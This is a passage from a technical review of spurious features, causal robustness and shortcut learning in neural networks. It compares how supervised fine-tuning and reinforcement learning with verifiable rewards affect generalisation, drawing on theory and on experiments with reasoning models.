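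A strictly causal predictor gives up some accuracy unnecessarily. A blood test result is an effect of the infection, not a cause, but it is as reliable in the second hospital as in the first if nothing changes how the test responds to infection. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study a "stable blanket" of features, which can include such effects but leaves out any effect that someone might tamper with and everything downstream of it. They model the tampering as a game in which someone reacts to the predictor to achieve a goal. For two common classes of goal, they prove that the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the causes alone. It has the best worst-case performance of any predictor only under further conditions, which their counterexamples show can't in general be dropped.

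None of this removes the loss of accuracy in the hospital example. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) proposes to resolve the conflict by aiming for accuracy under interventions instead of accuracy on the training distribution. That is a reason to prefer 80% accuracy in both hospitals, but the model that follows exposure still loses ten points in the first one. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) describes the choice more exactly, as one between a causal classifier, which loses the information in the spurious features, and a classifier that uses those features but loses accuracy when their relation to the label changes. In its simulations, larger shifts favoured the causal classifier.

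### When the causal features settle the answer

A well-posed maths problem, such as the one about Oliver's kiwis, leaves no such doubt. The same would be true of the hospital example if exposure always led to infection and nothing else did. A model that predicted infection from exposure alone would then score 100% in both hospitals. The ward would still agree with the answer 90% of the time in the first hospital, but ignoring it would not lower the model's accuracy.

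Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) formalize this distinction in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Features whose relation to the label stays the same everywhere are "fully informative" if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label, and "partially informative" otherwise. These features can be fully informative even when some labels are wrong. Suppose 5% of the answers in a set of maths problems are random misprints. Every model loses points on them, but a clause about small kiwis doesn't help to predict a misprint, so ignoring the clause doesn't lower accuracy. If the wrong answers came from an annotator who also subtracted the small kiwis, a model could raise its score by copying that mistake, so ignoring the clause would lower accuracy.

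A short derivation in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns programs that pick an algorithm for a given problem, shows what reliance on a spurious feature does in the fully informative case. Let $h$ be a predictor, and let $\bar h$ be its average output when the causal features stay fixed and the spurious one varies. If the spurious feature adds nothing about $y$, then

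$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar h-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar h)^2]$$

The last term is the error from relying on spurious features, and it can't be negative. The derivation is for deployment, when the spurious correlation no longer holds. But where the causal features determine the answer, the condition also holds in training, so relying on spurious features adds squared error even on familiar problems.

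Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, answered Tsipras and colleagues along similar lines. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the closest pair of training images with different labels was 0.212 apart, while attacks in such experiments usually move an image by 0.031. They then proved that if all classes lie at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and stays correct under any change up to $r$, because the changed image is still within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other. The data in the impossibility proof don't meet this condition, because $x_1$ is sometimes wrong and the noise in the weak features has no upper limit.

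Such a classifier can exist and still be hard to train. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave Yang and colleagues 93.8% accuracy and 0% under attack, while the most robust of the methods they first compared gave 84.5% and 48.6%. They blame the training methods for the lost accuracy and have some evidence for this. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, adding dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) to one robust method raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%.

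A classifier can also score perfectly in training without being robust. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label equals a causal feature that is 0 or 1, and a spurious feature, also 0 or 1, usually matches it. A classifier that gives the causal feature a weight of 1 and the spurious one a weight of 0.5, and predicts 1 when the weighted sum exceeds 0.75, makes no errors in training. If the spurious feature later takes the value 3, the sum is at least 1.5, so the classifier always predicts 1. A classifier that gives the spurious feature zero weight is just as accurate in training and never fails this way. Since both have perfect training accuracy, robustness depends on which one gradient training finds.

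### When the model can't always find the answer

A problem may contain enough information to determine its answer even if the model can't work it out. Suppose a model can derive the answer to 80% of a set of yes/no problems and knows when it has failed. A cue in the wording matches the right answer 90% of the time, on hard and easy problems alike. On the remaining 20%, the model can follow the cue or guess.

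| When the derivation fails, the model | Cue right 90% of the time | Cue right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| follows the cue | 80 + 18 = 98% | 80 + 2 = 82% |
| guesses | 80 + 10 = 90% | 80 + 10 = 90% |

There is still a trade-off here, even though every problem has a definite answer, but it is smaller than in the hospital example and shrinks as the model improves. If the model can derive a share $c$ of the answers, following the cue on the rest instead of guessing raises accuracy on familiar problems by $0.4(1-c)$ and lowers it by the same amount after the reversal. The difference is 8 points at $c = 0.8$ and 2 points at $c = 0.95$. A model that derives 96% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 98% both before and after the reversal, which matches what the model with $c = 0.8$ scores on familiar problems when it follows the cue.

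This result depends heavily on the assumption that the model can detect when its derivation has failed. Without that assumption, the model has a derived answer that is right 80% of the time, a cue that is right 90% of the time, and no way to tell which is right when they disagree. If their errors are independent, these are the same numbers as in the hospital example, and the most accurate policy is to follow the cue even where the derivation was sound. Greater competence again removes the conflict, because once derivations are right more than 90% of the time, the best policy is to follow them in every disagreement, and the cue no longer affects any answer.

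Zuo and Wang analyse a close statistical parallel, in which the model can't observe one of the causes. This hidden cause corresponds to the reasoning that the model can't complete. Their running example is $Y = C_1 + C_2 + \text{noise}$ and $X = C_1 - C_2 + \text{noise}$, where every term has variance 1 and $C_1$ is hidden. Predicting $Y$ from $C_2$ alone gives a mean squared error of 2. Adding $X$, which doesn't cause $Y$ but depends on $C_1$, lowers the error to 1.5. If $X$ then gains extra noise of variance $\delta^2$, the same predictor's error becomes $1.5 + \delta^2/4$, which is worse than ignoring $X$ once $\delta^2$ exceeds 2.

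Too little training data can have the same effect as too little skill. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies linear problems in which the causal features fully determine the target but there are fewer examples than features. In the simplest case, the target is $y = 2z_1 + 2z_2$, the spurious feature is $s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$, and the only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $y = 2$ and $s = 1$. Training picks the smallest weights that fit this example. Without $s$, it gives $z_1$ a weight of 2 and $z_2$ a weight of 0. With $s$, it gives $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, so the prediction becomes $z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$.

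The training example contains no information about $z_2$, so the spurious feature supplies $\alpha$ instead. If $\alpha$ is 2, the prediction is exact. If it is −2, the error on $z_2$ is twice as large as it would be without $s$. Removing a spurious feature can therefore lower accuracy even when the feature adds no new information, and whether it does depends on what the training data happened to leave out.

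Khani and Liang found that leaving out a spurious feature slightly lowered accuracy on pairs of handwritten digits. The task was to name the left digit, and the right digit matched it in 90% of the pairs. With 1,000 labelled examples, a network that also received the right digit's label as an input scored 92.7%, against 92.1% for one that didn't. On mismatched pairs, the network given the label scored 53.4%, against 64.1% for the other. The gap in accuracy shrank with more training data.

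Extra unlabelled data also closed the accuracy gap. Khani and Liang used the network with the extra input to label 50,000 more pairs, then added those pairs to the training data for a network without that input. The new network also scored 92.7%. This form of distillation kept the first network's accuracy while removing the dependence on the extra input.

More data helps here because the spurious feature only makes up for limited data. In noisy problems, more data can hurt. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) considers a learner that chooses the model giving the shortest combined description of model and data. If using a spurious feature improves prediction but requires a more complex model, this learner chooses the robust model when data are scarce and switches to the spurious feature when data are plentiful.

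### Missing cues and misleading cues

How much a spurious feature hurts also depends on how it changes between settings. If a third hospital had no wards, a predictor could use the ward where there is one, scoring 90%, and exposure where there isn't, scoring 80%, without losing accuracy in either place.

Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, turned this into a method. They adjusted a standard model and a robust one so that each model's average confidence matched its accuracy on familiar data, then averaged their probabilities. When the cue used by the standard model is absent, that model's output should have little effect on the average, and the robust model's output should determine the prediction. The table gives average accuracies over eleven natural shifts, such as animal photographs from new camera locations.

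| Model | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Combined | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The combined model beats both of the others on both kinds of data, so the trade-off between the original two was avoidable. Kumar and colleagues proved that combining models achieves this when the cues are missing or weakened, assuming that the two models' outputs are independent given the label. They also proved that when a cue reverses, the combined model's accuracy on shifted data lies between those of the other two. Their experiments matched these results, including one with pictures in which waterbirds mostly appeared against water in training and against land in the test.

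The clause about small kiwis is closer to a reversed cue than to a missing one, because it suggests a wrong calculation. Averaging a distilled model with a more robust one would therefore probably help less on such tests than these figures indicate.

### Problems with checkable answers

The proof by Tsipras and colleagues does not apply to a well-posed problem with a correct answer key, because its text determines the answer. Real problem collections also contain ambiguous problems and wrong answer keys. On those problems, a cue can raise even an ideal solver's score, but by no more than their share of the collection.

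The theorem by Yang and colleagues doesn't carry over directly either. It applies only when examples with different answers are far apart, but changing a single digit, as when Friday's count goes from 44 to 45, changes the answer. The theorem isn't necessary for mathematics, though, because a solver that works only from the causal features gets both versions right, however similar they look.

The worst-case argument for causal predictors is stated exactly for linear models, but its general idea applies well to irrelevant clauses. Such a clause doesn't change how the answer depends on the quantities, and a test writer can make it as misleading as they like.

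The assumption of unlimited competence clearly fails for today's smaller models. A model with three billion parameters fails to solve many competition problems, and using a cue on those problems can raise its accuracy. Such a model could show a gap like the one Fu and colleagues reported, but better reasoning can close it. DeepScaleR's results are consistent with this, since it beat the distilled model it started from on both versions of MATH500.

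The case for a forced trade-off is weaker still because most maths answers are numbers, not a choice between yes and no. A blind guess at a number is almost always wrong, so the model in the table above would score about 80% if it guessed whenever it couldn't derive an answer. If it followed the cue in those cases instead, it would score 98% on familiar problems and 82% after the reversal. The cue then does harm only when the model follows it in place of a derivation that would have succeeded, as when a model that can add up the kiwis subtracts five of them anyway. If the model's derivations are more reliable than the cue, this mistake doesn't raise its accuracy on familiar problems.

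## Theory: why a better fit can strengthen spurious features

A solver that uses only the causal features of a well-posed maths problem is both accurate and robust, but training may not produce one. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, repeatedly changes a model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If a spurious feature is easier to learn than the causal one, relying on it can lower the loss fastest.

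### A linear example

Suppose each label $y$ is +1 or −1 and two features predict it perfectly in training. The causal feature is $x_c = y$. The spurious feature is three times larger, $x_s = 3y$. A linear model predicts the sign of $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$, and both weights start at zero. The logistic loss is the two-answer version of the token loss used in SFT:

$$\ell = \log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad m = y\,(w_c x_c + w_s x_s) = w_c + 3w_s$$

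The margin $m$ is positive when the prediction is right. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_c = \frac{\eta}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \Delta w_s = \frac{3\eta}{1+e^{m}}$$

The spurious weight therefore stays three times as large as the causal one. Because the spurious feature is also three times as large, it contributes nine times as much to the decision. The table uses a learning rate of 1.

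| Steps | $w_c$ | $w_s$ | Loss | Margin in training | Margin if the spurious feature reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.0067 | 5 | −4 |
| About 2,200 | 1 | 3 | 0.000045 | 10 | −8 |

After one training step, the model gets every training example right, but it gets every example wrong if the spurious feature reverses. Further training keeps lowering the loss by increasing both weights, which also makes the model more confident in its wrong answers after the reversal.

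Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this growth never stops if a linear model can classify all its training data correctly. The weights grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and their direction approaches the max-margin solution, which keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. Here that solution has the same 3 to 1 ratio, so longer training doesn't help.

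The logistic loss makes the weights grow endlessly, but any loss or reward that depends only on the model's score would change them in the same 3-to-1 ratio. Suppose the model chooses its answer at random, with probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$ of being right, and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. Raising the expected reward means raising $m$, which again increases the spurious weight three times as fast as the other, so reinforcement learning would also end at 0% after the reversal. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) proves a more general version of this result for rewards that a model can earn with a shortcut alone. If RLVR makes reasoning models more robust, it must do so through something this example leaves out.

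### When the training data contain counterexamples

If the spurious feature has the wrong sign in 10% of the training examples, the max-margin solution gives it no weight, because any weight would bring the counterexamples closer to the boundary. But Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that gradient descent can take an extremely long time to reach this solution.

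At first, all examples have about the same influence on the weights, so the 90% where the spurious feature matches the label outweigh the 10% where it doesn't, and the spurious weight grows. Later steps could remove it, but by then the loss is so small that the steps are tiny. Under the closely related exponential loss, the spurious feature's contribution to the margin settles at $\tfrac12\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 1.1$, while the causal contribution grows roughly as $\ln(0.6\,t)$, where $t$ is training time. The spurious contribution is 17% of the causal one at $t = 1{,}000$ and 8% at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$.

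Reversing the spurious feature alone no longer causes errors in this model, because the causal contribution is larger. But at $t = 1{,}000$ the model would still err if the spurious feature were also six times stronger than in training, so counterexamples protect a model only against shifts of limited size.

How common the counterexamples must be depends on how strong the spurious feature is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the spurious feature to dominate in a linear model of this kind:

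$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

Here $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and causal features, and $\alpha$ is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. If $\beta_s = 3$ and $\beta_c = 1$, the condition holds when $\alpha$ exceeds two thirds.

Nagarajan and colleagues also tested the effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each image, one with a mark that agreed with the label and one with a mark that disagreed, so the mark did not predict the label. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates added no new images, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the mark.

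Their other explanation concerns exceptions, the examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong label. In their data, a linear model using only the causal features needed larger weights to fit more examples. A model can keep its weights smaller by using the spurious feature for most examples and the causal features to fit only the exceptions. For linear models on a class of simple tasks, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that reliance on the spurious feature disappears when the data create neither problem. In those tasks, at least, the reliance comes from the combination of data and training algorithm.

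### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Real features differ in complexity as well as size. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules even when more complex ones would work as well or better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature (*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, 2020). A feature that is low for one class and high for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose values alternate between the classes in bands needs several.

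In one experiment, each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 paired with a photograph of a car or truck, and both the digit and the vehicle indicated the class. The networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and swapping the vehicles at random did not change their predictions. They could have used the vehicles, since one of the networks scored 95.4% on the vehicles alone.

Shah and colleagues then used a synthetic dataset in which the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100%. Networks still relied entirely on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. When the researchers removed that feature, the same kinds of network reached 100%. Here simplicity bias lowered accuracy on familiar data too, so a training method that overcame it would improve both accuracy and robustness, with no trade-off between them.

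*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for one mechanism behind such results. Once a model classifies an example correctly with one feature, that example has little further influence on the weights, so little gradient remains for learning a second feature. In the linear example, the causal weight is about 0.70 after 100 steps, compared with about 4.6 without the spurious feature.

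Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, defined this formally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first makes the trained model respond less to the second. They proved that this happens in a linearised network with two features of unequal strength whose learning interacts. They proposed penalising large output scores instead of large weights, so that the model can't become extremely confident using one feature. But this wouldn't help in the linear example, where the two features always agree and every update has the same 3-to-1 ratio.

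Newer work extends the idea to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, analysed a simplified transformer that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Early in learning, the weight $v$ for a feature of strength $\lambda$ follows

$$\tau\,\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2$$

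where $\tau$ is a constant. From the same small starting weight, a feature three times as strong takes off nine times sooner.

Gangavarapu and colleagues then tried to counter this bias in real language models. They trained a small model briefly, identified the examples whose loss stayed high, and repeated or augmented those examples in the main training data. Accuracy on maths tasks rose by up to 18% in relative terms. They did not measure reliance on spurious features, but the result fits the view that better data can weaken simplicity bias without lowering accuracy. More data may also help. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* predicts that a learner abandons a simple shortcut once it has enough data for a complex feature's better predictions to outweigh its added complexity.

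### What SFT and RLVR reinforce

The linear example has a single decision, but a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers. SFT makes every token of the teacher's response more probable, including the template, the style and any habits irrelevant to the answer. GRPO instead raises or lowers the probability of the model's own attempts, depending on their advantages.

Suppose the teacher starts every solution with "Okay", and the student does so half the time. SFT pushes the student's probability of "Okay" towards 1, whether or not the word helps. Under GRPO, suppose four of the student's eight attempts start with "Okay", and one of those four is correct, as is one of the other four. The advantages of the four "Okay" attempts are +1.73 for the correct one and −0.58 for each of the others. These add up to zero, so the reward gives no net push towards or away from the word.

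Chance can still make an update favour a spurious feature. If both correct attempts happened to start with "Okay", the advantages of all the attempts starting with "Okay" would add up to +2.3. Over many problems these chance effects should mostly cancel, although clipping could amplify a habit that the model already favours, as *Spurious Rewards* proposed. RLVR may also preserve old habits if training on the model's own outputs favours "KL-minimal" solutions, which change its output probabilities as little as possible.

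An opening word is harmless, but robustness depends on habits that connect a problem's wording to the steps of its solution, such as using every number in the problem. In clean training problems, where every number matters, a teacher's solution uses them all, so SFT can lower the loss by teaching the student to copy the next unused number into the next equation. RLVR also reinforces this habit on clean problems, because attempts that follow it often earn the reward.

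GRPO and SFT differ more when a training problem contains an irrelevant number. If the student subtracts the five small kiwis, its answer is wrong, and GRPO makes that whole attempt less probable as long as another attempt succeeds. In SFT, the teacher's solution doesn't subtract them, but this affects only a few of its thousands of tokens. The student can predict most of the other tokens equally well without learning why the number is irrelevant.

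This account predicts that SFT will change a model's style quickly, and that its loss can fall a long way before its reasoning improves. If the teacher's solutions are uniform, the student should also come to depend more on cues that happen to accompany each step. RLVR should weaken habits that lower reward during training, strengthen those that raise it, and leave the rest roughly as they were in the starting model. A needless action can therefore persist until the reward accounts for it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), for example, eliminated cue-triggered tool calls by rewarding only necessary ones.

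Fu and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. It predicts their finding that a distilled model loses more accuracy when irrelevant numbers appear. But GRPO also made their model much less sensitive to irrelevant numbers, and ordinary maths problems probably contain few of these for the reward to act on. If so, most of the improvement came from something else, such as more careful reasoning in general.

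### When rewarding answers teaches the right procedure

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved that rewarding only the final answer can teach a model a sound procedure in one simple task, if the training data include enough easy problems.

The model receives, in arbitrary order, the links of two separate chains of $n$ points each. It also receives a starting point and must name the last point of the chain that contains it. If the links are A→B, B→C, P→Q and Q→R and the starting point is A, the answer is C. The model writes one point at a time until it writes the end of either chain, and it earns a reward of 1 if that end is correct.

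Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers must write intermediate steps to solve this task for every chain length. The direct method is to follow the links forward, but the reward doesn't require it. A model that steps mostly backward, sometimes forward and almost never to the other chain will wander for a long time but still finish at the right end. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that such a model can earn a reward as close to 1 as desired.

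Their positive theorem concerns a transformer with one simplified layer. At the start of training it must already be somewhat more likely to step forward than backward, and it must have some chance of switching chains. Suppose a share $c$ of the training problems start within a fixed number of steps of the end, however long the chains are. Training then makes every step a forward step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, from any starting point, within a time of order

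$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The trained model can therefore solve problems longer than those it trained on. The proof also requires the remaining problems to be far from the end, with none of intermediate length. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this is a limitation of the proof, because training also succeeded in experiments that included intermediate problems.

If the training set has no easy problems, so that every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

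The reason is that an untrained model almost always loses its place on a long chain. In a simplified example, suppose that at each step it has a 10% chance of jumping, after which it is equally likely to reach either end, and otherwise moves forward. On a problem three steps from the end, it avoids jumping 73% of the time and answers correctly about 86% of the time. At 50 steps, it avoids jumping only 0.5% of the time and answers correctly about 50.3% of the time. Making the model slightly more likely to move forward barely changes that accuracy, so the reward provides almost no training signal.

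Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it on systems of arithmetic equations, rewarding the final answer and the required format, and tested it on problems of complexity 15. Training only on problems of that complexity gave 52.9% accuracy. An even mixture of complexities from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mixture from 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though it included no problems as hard as those in the test. A further experiment showed that the greater variety of training problems did not fully explain the improvement. Training only on very simple problems also failed.

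These results support the claim that RLVR can generalise to harder instances. They are weaker evidence about causal robustness, because the chain task contains no spurious feature. The wandering solution is inefficient, but it still depends on the links that determine the answer. If the right end of each chain had a distinctive label, the model could earn the reward by looking for that label, and the theorem doesn't show which method training would find. In practice, the easy problems that help in this theorem could do harm if they are the ones shortcuts solve most often.

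The theorem also does not show an advantage over SFT. A teacher's solution to the chain task would demonstrate every forward step, so SFT might learn the same procedure faster.

### Comparing the models' internal features

Some researchers have looked inside trained models for the difference between SFT and RL. In their work, a "feature" is a recurring pattern in a model's internal activity, not a property of the problem. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 maths problems, one with GRPO and the other with SFT on a stronger model's solutions.

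They compared the copies with a sparse crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity of several models using one shared list of patterns. They measured how much each pattern contributes to the original model and to the trained one. Most patterns were shared, but SFT added many that were almost exclusive to the trained model and nearly eliminated many of the original ones. GRPO did much less of both. The patterns most specific to the SFT model appeared early in training and stayed, while those most specific to the GRPO model kept changing until near the end.

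The token-level account predicts this, but a simpler explanation is the learning rate, which was 50 times higher for SFT than for GRPO. Larger updates could create more new patterns under either method.

The GRPO models also did better on familiar problems, the reverse of Fu and colleagues' result. On MATH500, the GRPO copy of Qwen3-4B scored 77.0% and the SFT copy 68.4%. On SciQ, a science test, the GRPO copy scored 89.5%, the original model 78.5% and the SFT copy 51.8%. In this experiment, a developer would have had no reason to choose the SFT copy for its accuracy.

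To find which patterns help the GRPO models generalise, Shi and colleagues collected questions outside mathematics that the original model got wrong and the GRPO model got right. They identified 50 patterns in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one that were more active in the GRPO version across five tests. Switching these off made the GRPO models fail between 14% and 46% of the selected questions. Amplifying them in the original models corrected between 12.5% and 56%.

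The selection of questions makes these figures look stronger than they are. The GRPO models started at 100% on these questions and the original models at 0%, so any disturbance could only lower the first score and raise the second. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, amplification corrected 28% and 33% of the original models' errors, while random guessing would have corrected about half. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen patterns. Such a comparison would show how much of the effect is specific to the patterns they identified.

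*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* examines whether the damage from SFT is necessary for its benefits. It also finds that SFT on chains of thought adapts some of the original model's patterns and suppresses others. The model didn't learn to reason when the researchers prevented training from changing the patterns shared by the original and finetuned models, but it still learned when they instead protected the patterns found only in the original. This suggests that SFT could improve reasoning with less loss of general ability. Neither study tested whether the patterns that SFT adds or strengthens respond to spurious features of a problem, so the link between these internal changes and causal robustness is still a conjecture.

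## Experiments comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 trained copies of the same model with supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, then compared them on altered tests. They reached conflicting conclusions. They mostly changed the rules, difficulty or subject of the problems. None added an irrelevant clause to a familiar problem, so a model could do well in all six and still be misled by such a clause.

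### Changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), whose paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* gave this debate its slogan, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In General Points, a card game, the player combines card values to make 24. The jack, queen and king counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, a simulation of real city streets, the model follows directions to a destination. It chose compass directions such as "northeast" in training and turns such as "slightly right" in the test.

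Chu and colleagues started with two copies of the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model), which had already had some SFT. They gave one copy more SFT and the other RL, using the same amount of computation for each. In the RL runs, a program checked each answer and returned the result as text, and the model could then revise its answer. The table gives accuracy under the changed rules. For navigation, accuracy is the share of individual moves that were right.

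| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More SFT lowered accuracy in every row, while RL raised it. But in the card game, the model trained with RL still failed on about 85% of hands, and its gain depended on repeated attempts. RL improved accuracy under the changed rule by only 0.48 percentage points with one round of checking per hand, compared with 5.99 points with ten rounds.

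The RL results also depended on the earlier SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the original model without SFT, every run failed because the checking program could not score the model's long, rambling responses. When they started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, RL could not restore accuracy under the new rule, and the model kept using the old one.

In a further experiment that came closer to testing causal robustness, Chu and colleagues trained models on pictures of black cards and tested them on red ones. A card's colour has no bearing on the answer. RL raised accuracy on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while more SFT lowered it to 13.7%. But colour never varied in training, so the SFT model could not have learned a false link between colour and answer. SFT made the model worse at recognising cards in general, and never matched RL on the familiar version of the picture task. Poorer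 card recognition may therefore explain much of the gap.

### The fake environment test

Chu and colleagues concluded that SFT tends to make models memorise their training data. Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in General Points and in the box-pushing game Sokoban. They suspected a narrower cause than SFT itself, namely that the instructions never changed during training.

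A Sokoban model that outputs "up" when the prompt has renamed that move "1" may have lost the ability to play, or it may be playing well with the old names. An ordinary test scores both as failures. Lin and colleagues separated the two cases with a fake environment, in which the prompt gives the new names but the scoring program accepts only the old ones. After SFT on answers without reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 98% of the time on familiar puzzles and never when the moves had numbers for names. It succeeded 93% of the time in the fake environment, so it could still plan but was ignoring the new names.

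Early in SFT, most of the model's responses used the names that the prompt asked for, but this share fell rapidly as training continued. SFT therefore removed an existing tendency to follow the prompt's instructions. RL on the same fixed prompt weakens this tendency less, even though it doesn't reward it either, as one would expect if RLVR doesn't change behavior that has no effect on the reward.

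Lin and colleagues then varied the prompts in the training data and, separately, replaced the bare answers with chains of thought. In each Sokoban prompt, they used random words as names for the four moves and stated what each word meant. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards, for example making all three worth 8, or making them worth 7, 8 and 9. The table shows the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B.

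| Training | Sokoban: familiar | Sokoban: moves called 1 to 4 | Sokoban: fake | Cards: familiar | Cards: faces worth 5 | Cards: faces worth 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, fixed prompt | 98% | 0% | 93% | 61% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 0% | 78% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT on chains of thought, fixed prompt | 100% | 80% | 3% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT on chains of thought, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 0% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
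| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 0% | 93% | 80% | 80% |

Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed moves but lowered accuracy on familiar puzzles by seven points. They barely helped with the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, in which face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy there rose only from 6% to 7%, whereas chains of thought raised it to 86%. No card was worth more than 10 in training, so a hand with a 13 requires unfamiliar sums, and a model that outputs only the final formula must do them without written working. SFT's failure in the card game therefore had at least two causes, the fixed prompt and the lack of written reasoning.

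The SFT model with both changes beat the RL model on every familiar and changed task in the table, but the comparison was tilted towards SFT. Its chains of thought came from Qwen3-8B after Lin and colleagues had trained it with RL on the same games, so the SFT model was partly learning from the results of RL. They also report no RL run with varied prompts. When both methods used a fixed prompt and written reasoning, neither was consistently better. SFT led by 80% to 69% when the Sokoban moves were named with numbers, but RL led by 55% to 22% when the names were a random mix of symbols, digits and letters.

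Lin and colleagues reported each method's best checkpoint, chosen by its average over the familiar and changed tasks. Because these were also the test tasks, this choice may have inflated every method's results. A developer who doesn't know how the problems will change can't choose checkpoints this way.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a forced trade-off between accuracy on familiar tasks and robustness, because better training data improved both. The SFT model's accuracy rose from 61% to 96% on familiar hands and from 6% to 89% on hands with the hardest new rule.

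Lin and colleagues also corrected the opposite fault to the one in the kiwi problem, since their models ignored a relevant rule rather than using an irrelevant detail. Varying the rules in training teaches a model to read them but gives it no practice at ignoring irrelevant numbers.

### Transfer from mathematics to other subjects

Other researchers trained models only on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began with more than 20 published reasoning models. They measured transfer with an index:

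$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

A positive index means that a model that improved in mathematics also improved elsewhere. RL-trained models consistently had higher indices than SFT-trained ones, and many SFT-trained models had negative indices on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. But the RL-trained and SFT-trained models also differed in training data, size and base model.

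Huan and colleagues therefore trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of maths problems. The SFT copy learned from correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the RL copy used GRPO. The RL copy averaged 53.8% on four maths tests, against 49.8% for the SFT copy, and also did better outside mathematics. As in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, there was no trade-off between the methods, because RL led on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The RL copy's token probabilities also stayed closer to the base model's. *RL's Razor* (2025) links distance from the base model to forgetting.

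The index can mislead, and the raw scores are more informative. Another SFT copy, trained on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its thinking mode off, had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, compared with 79.6 for the RL copy. This index was high because the SFT copy's maths had barely improved, which made the denominator small, and its score on one planning test had jumped from 10.7% to 69.3%.

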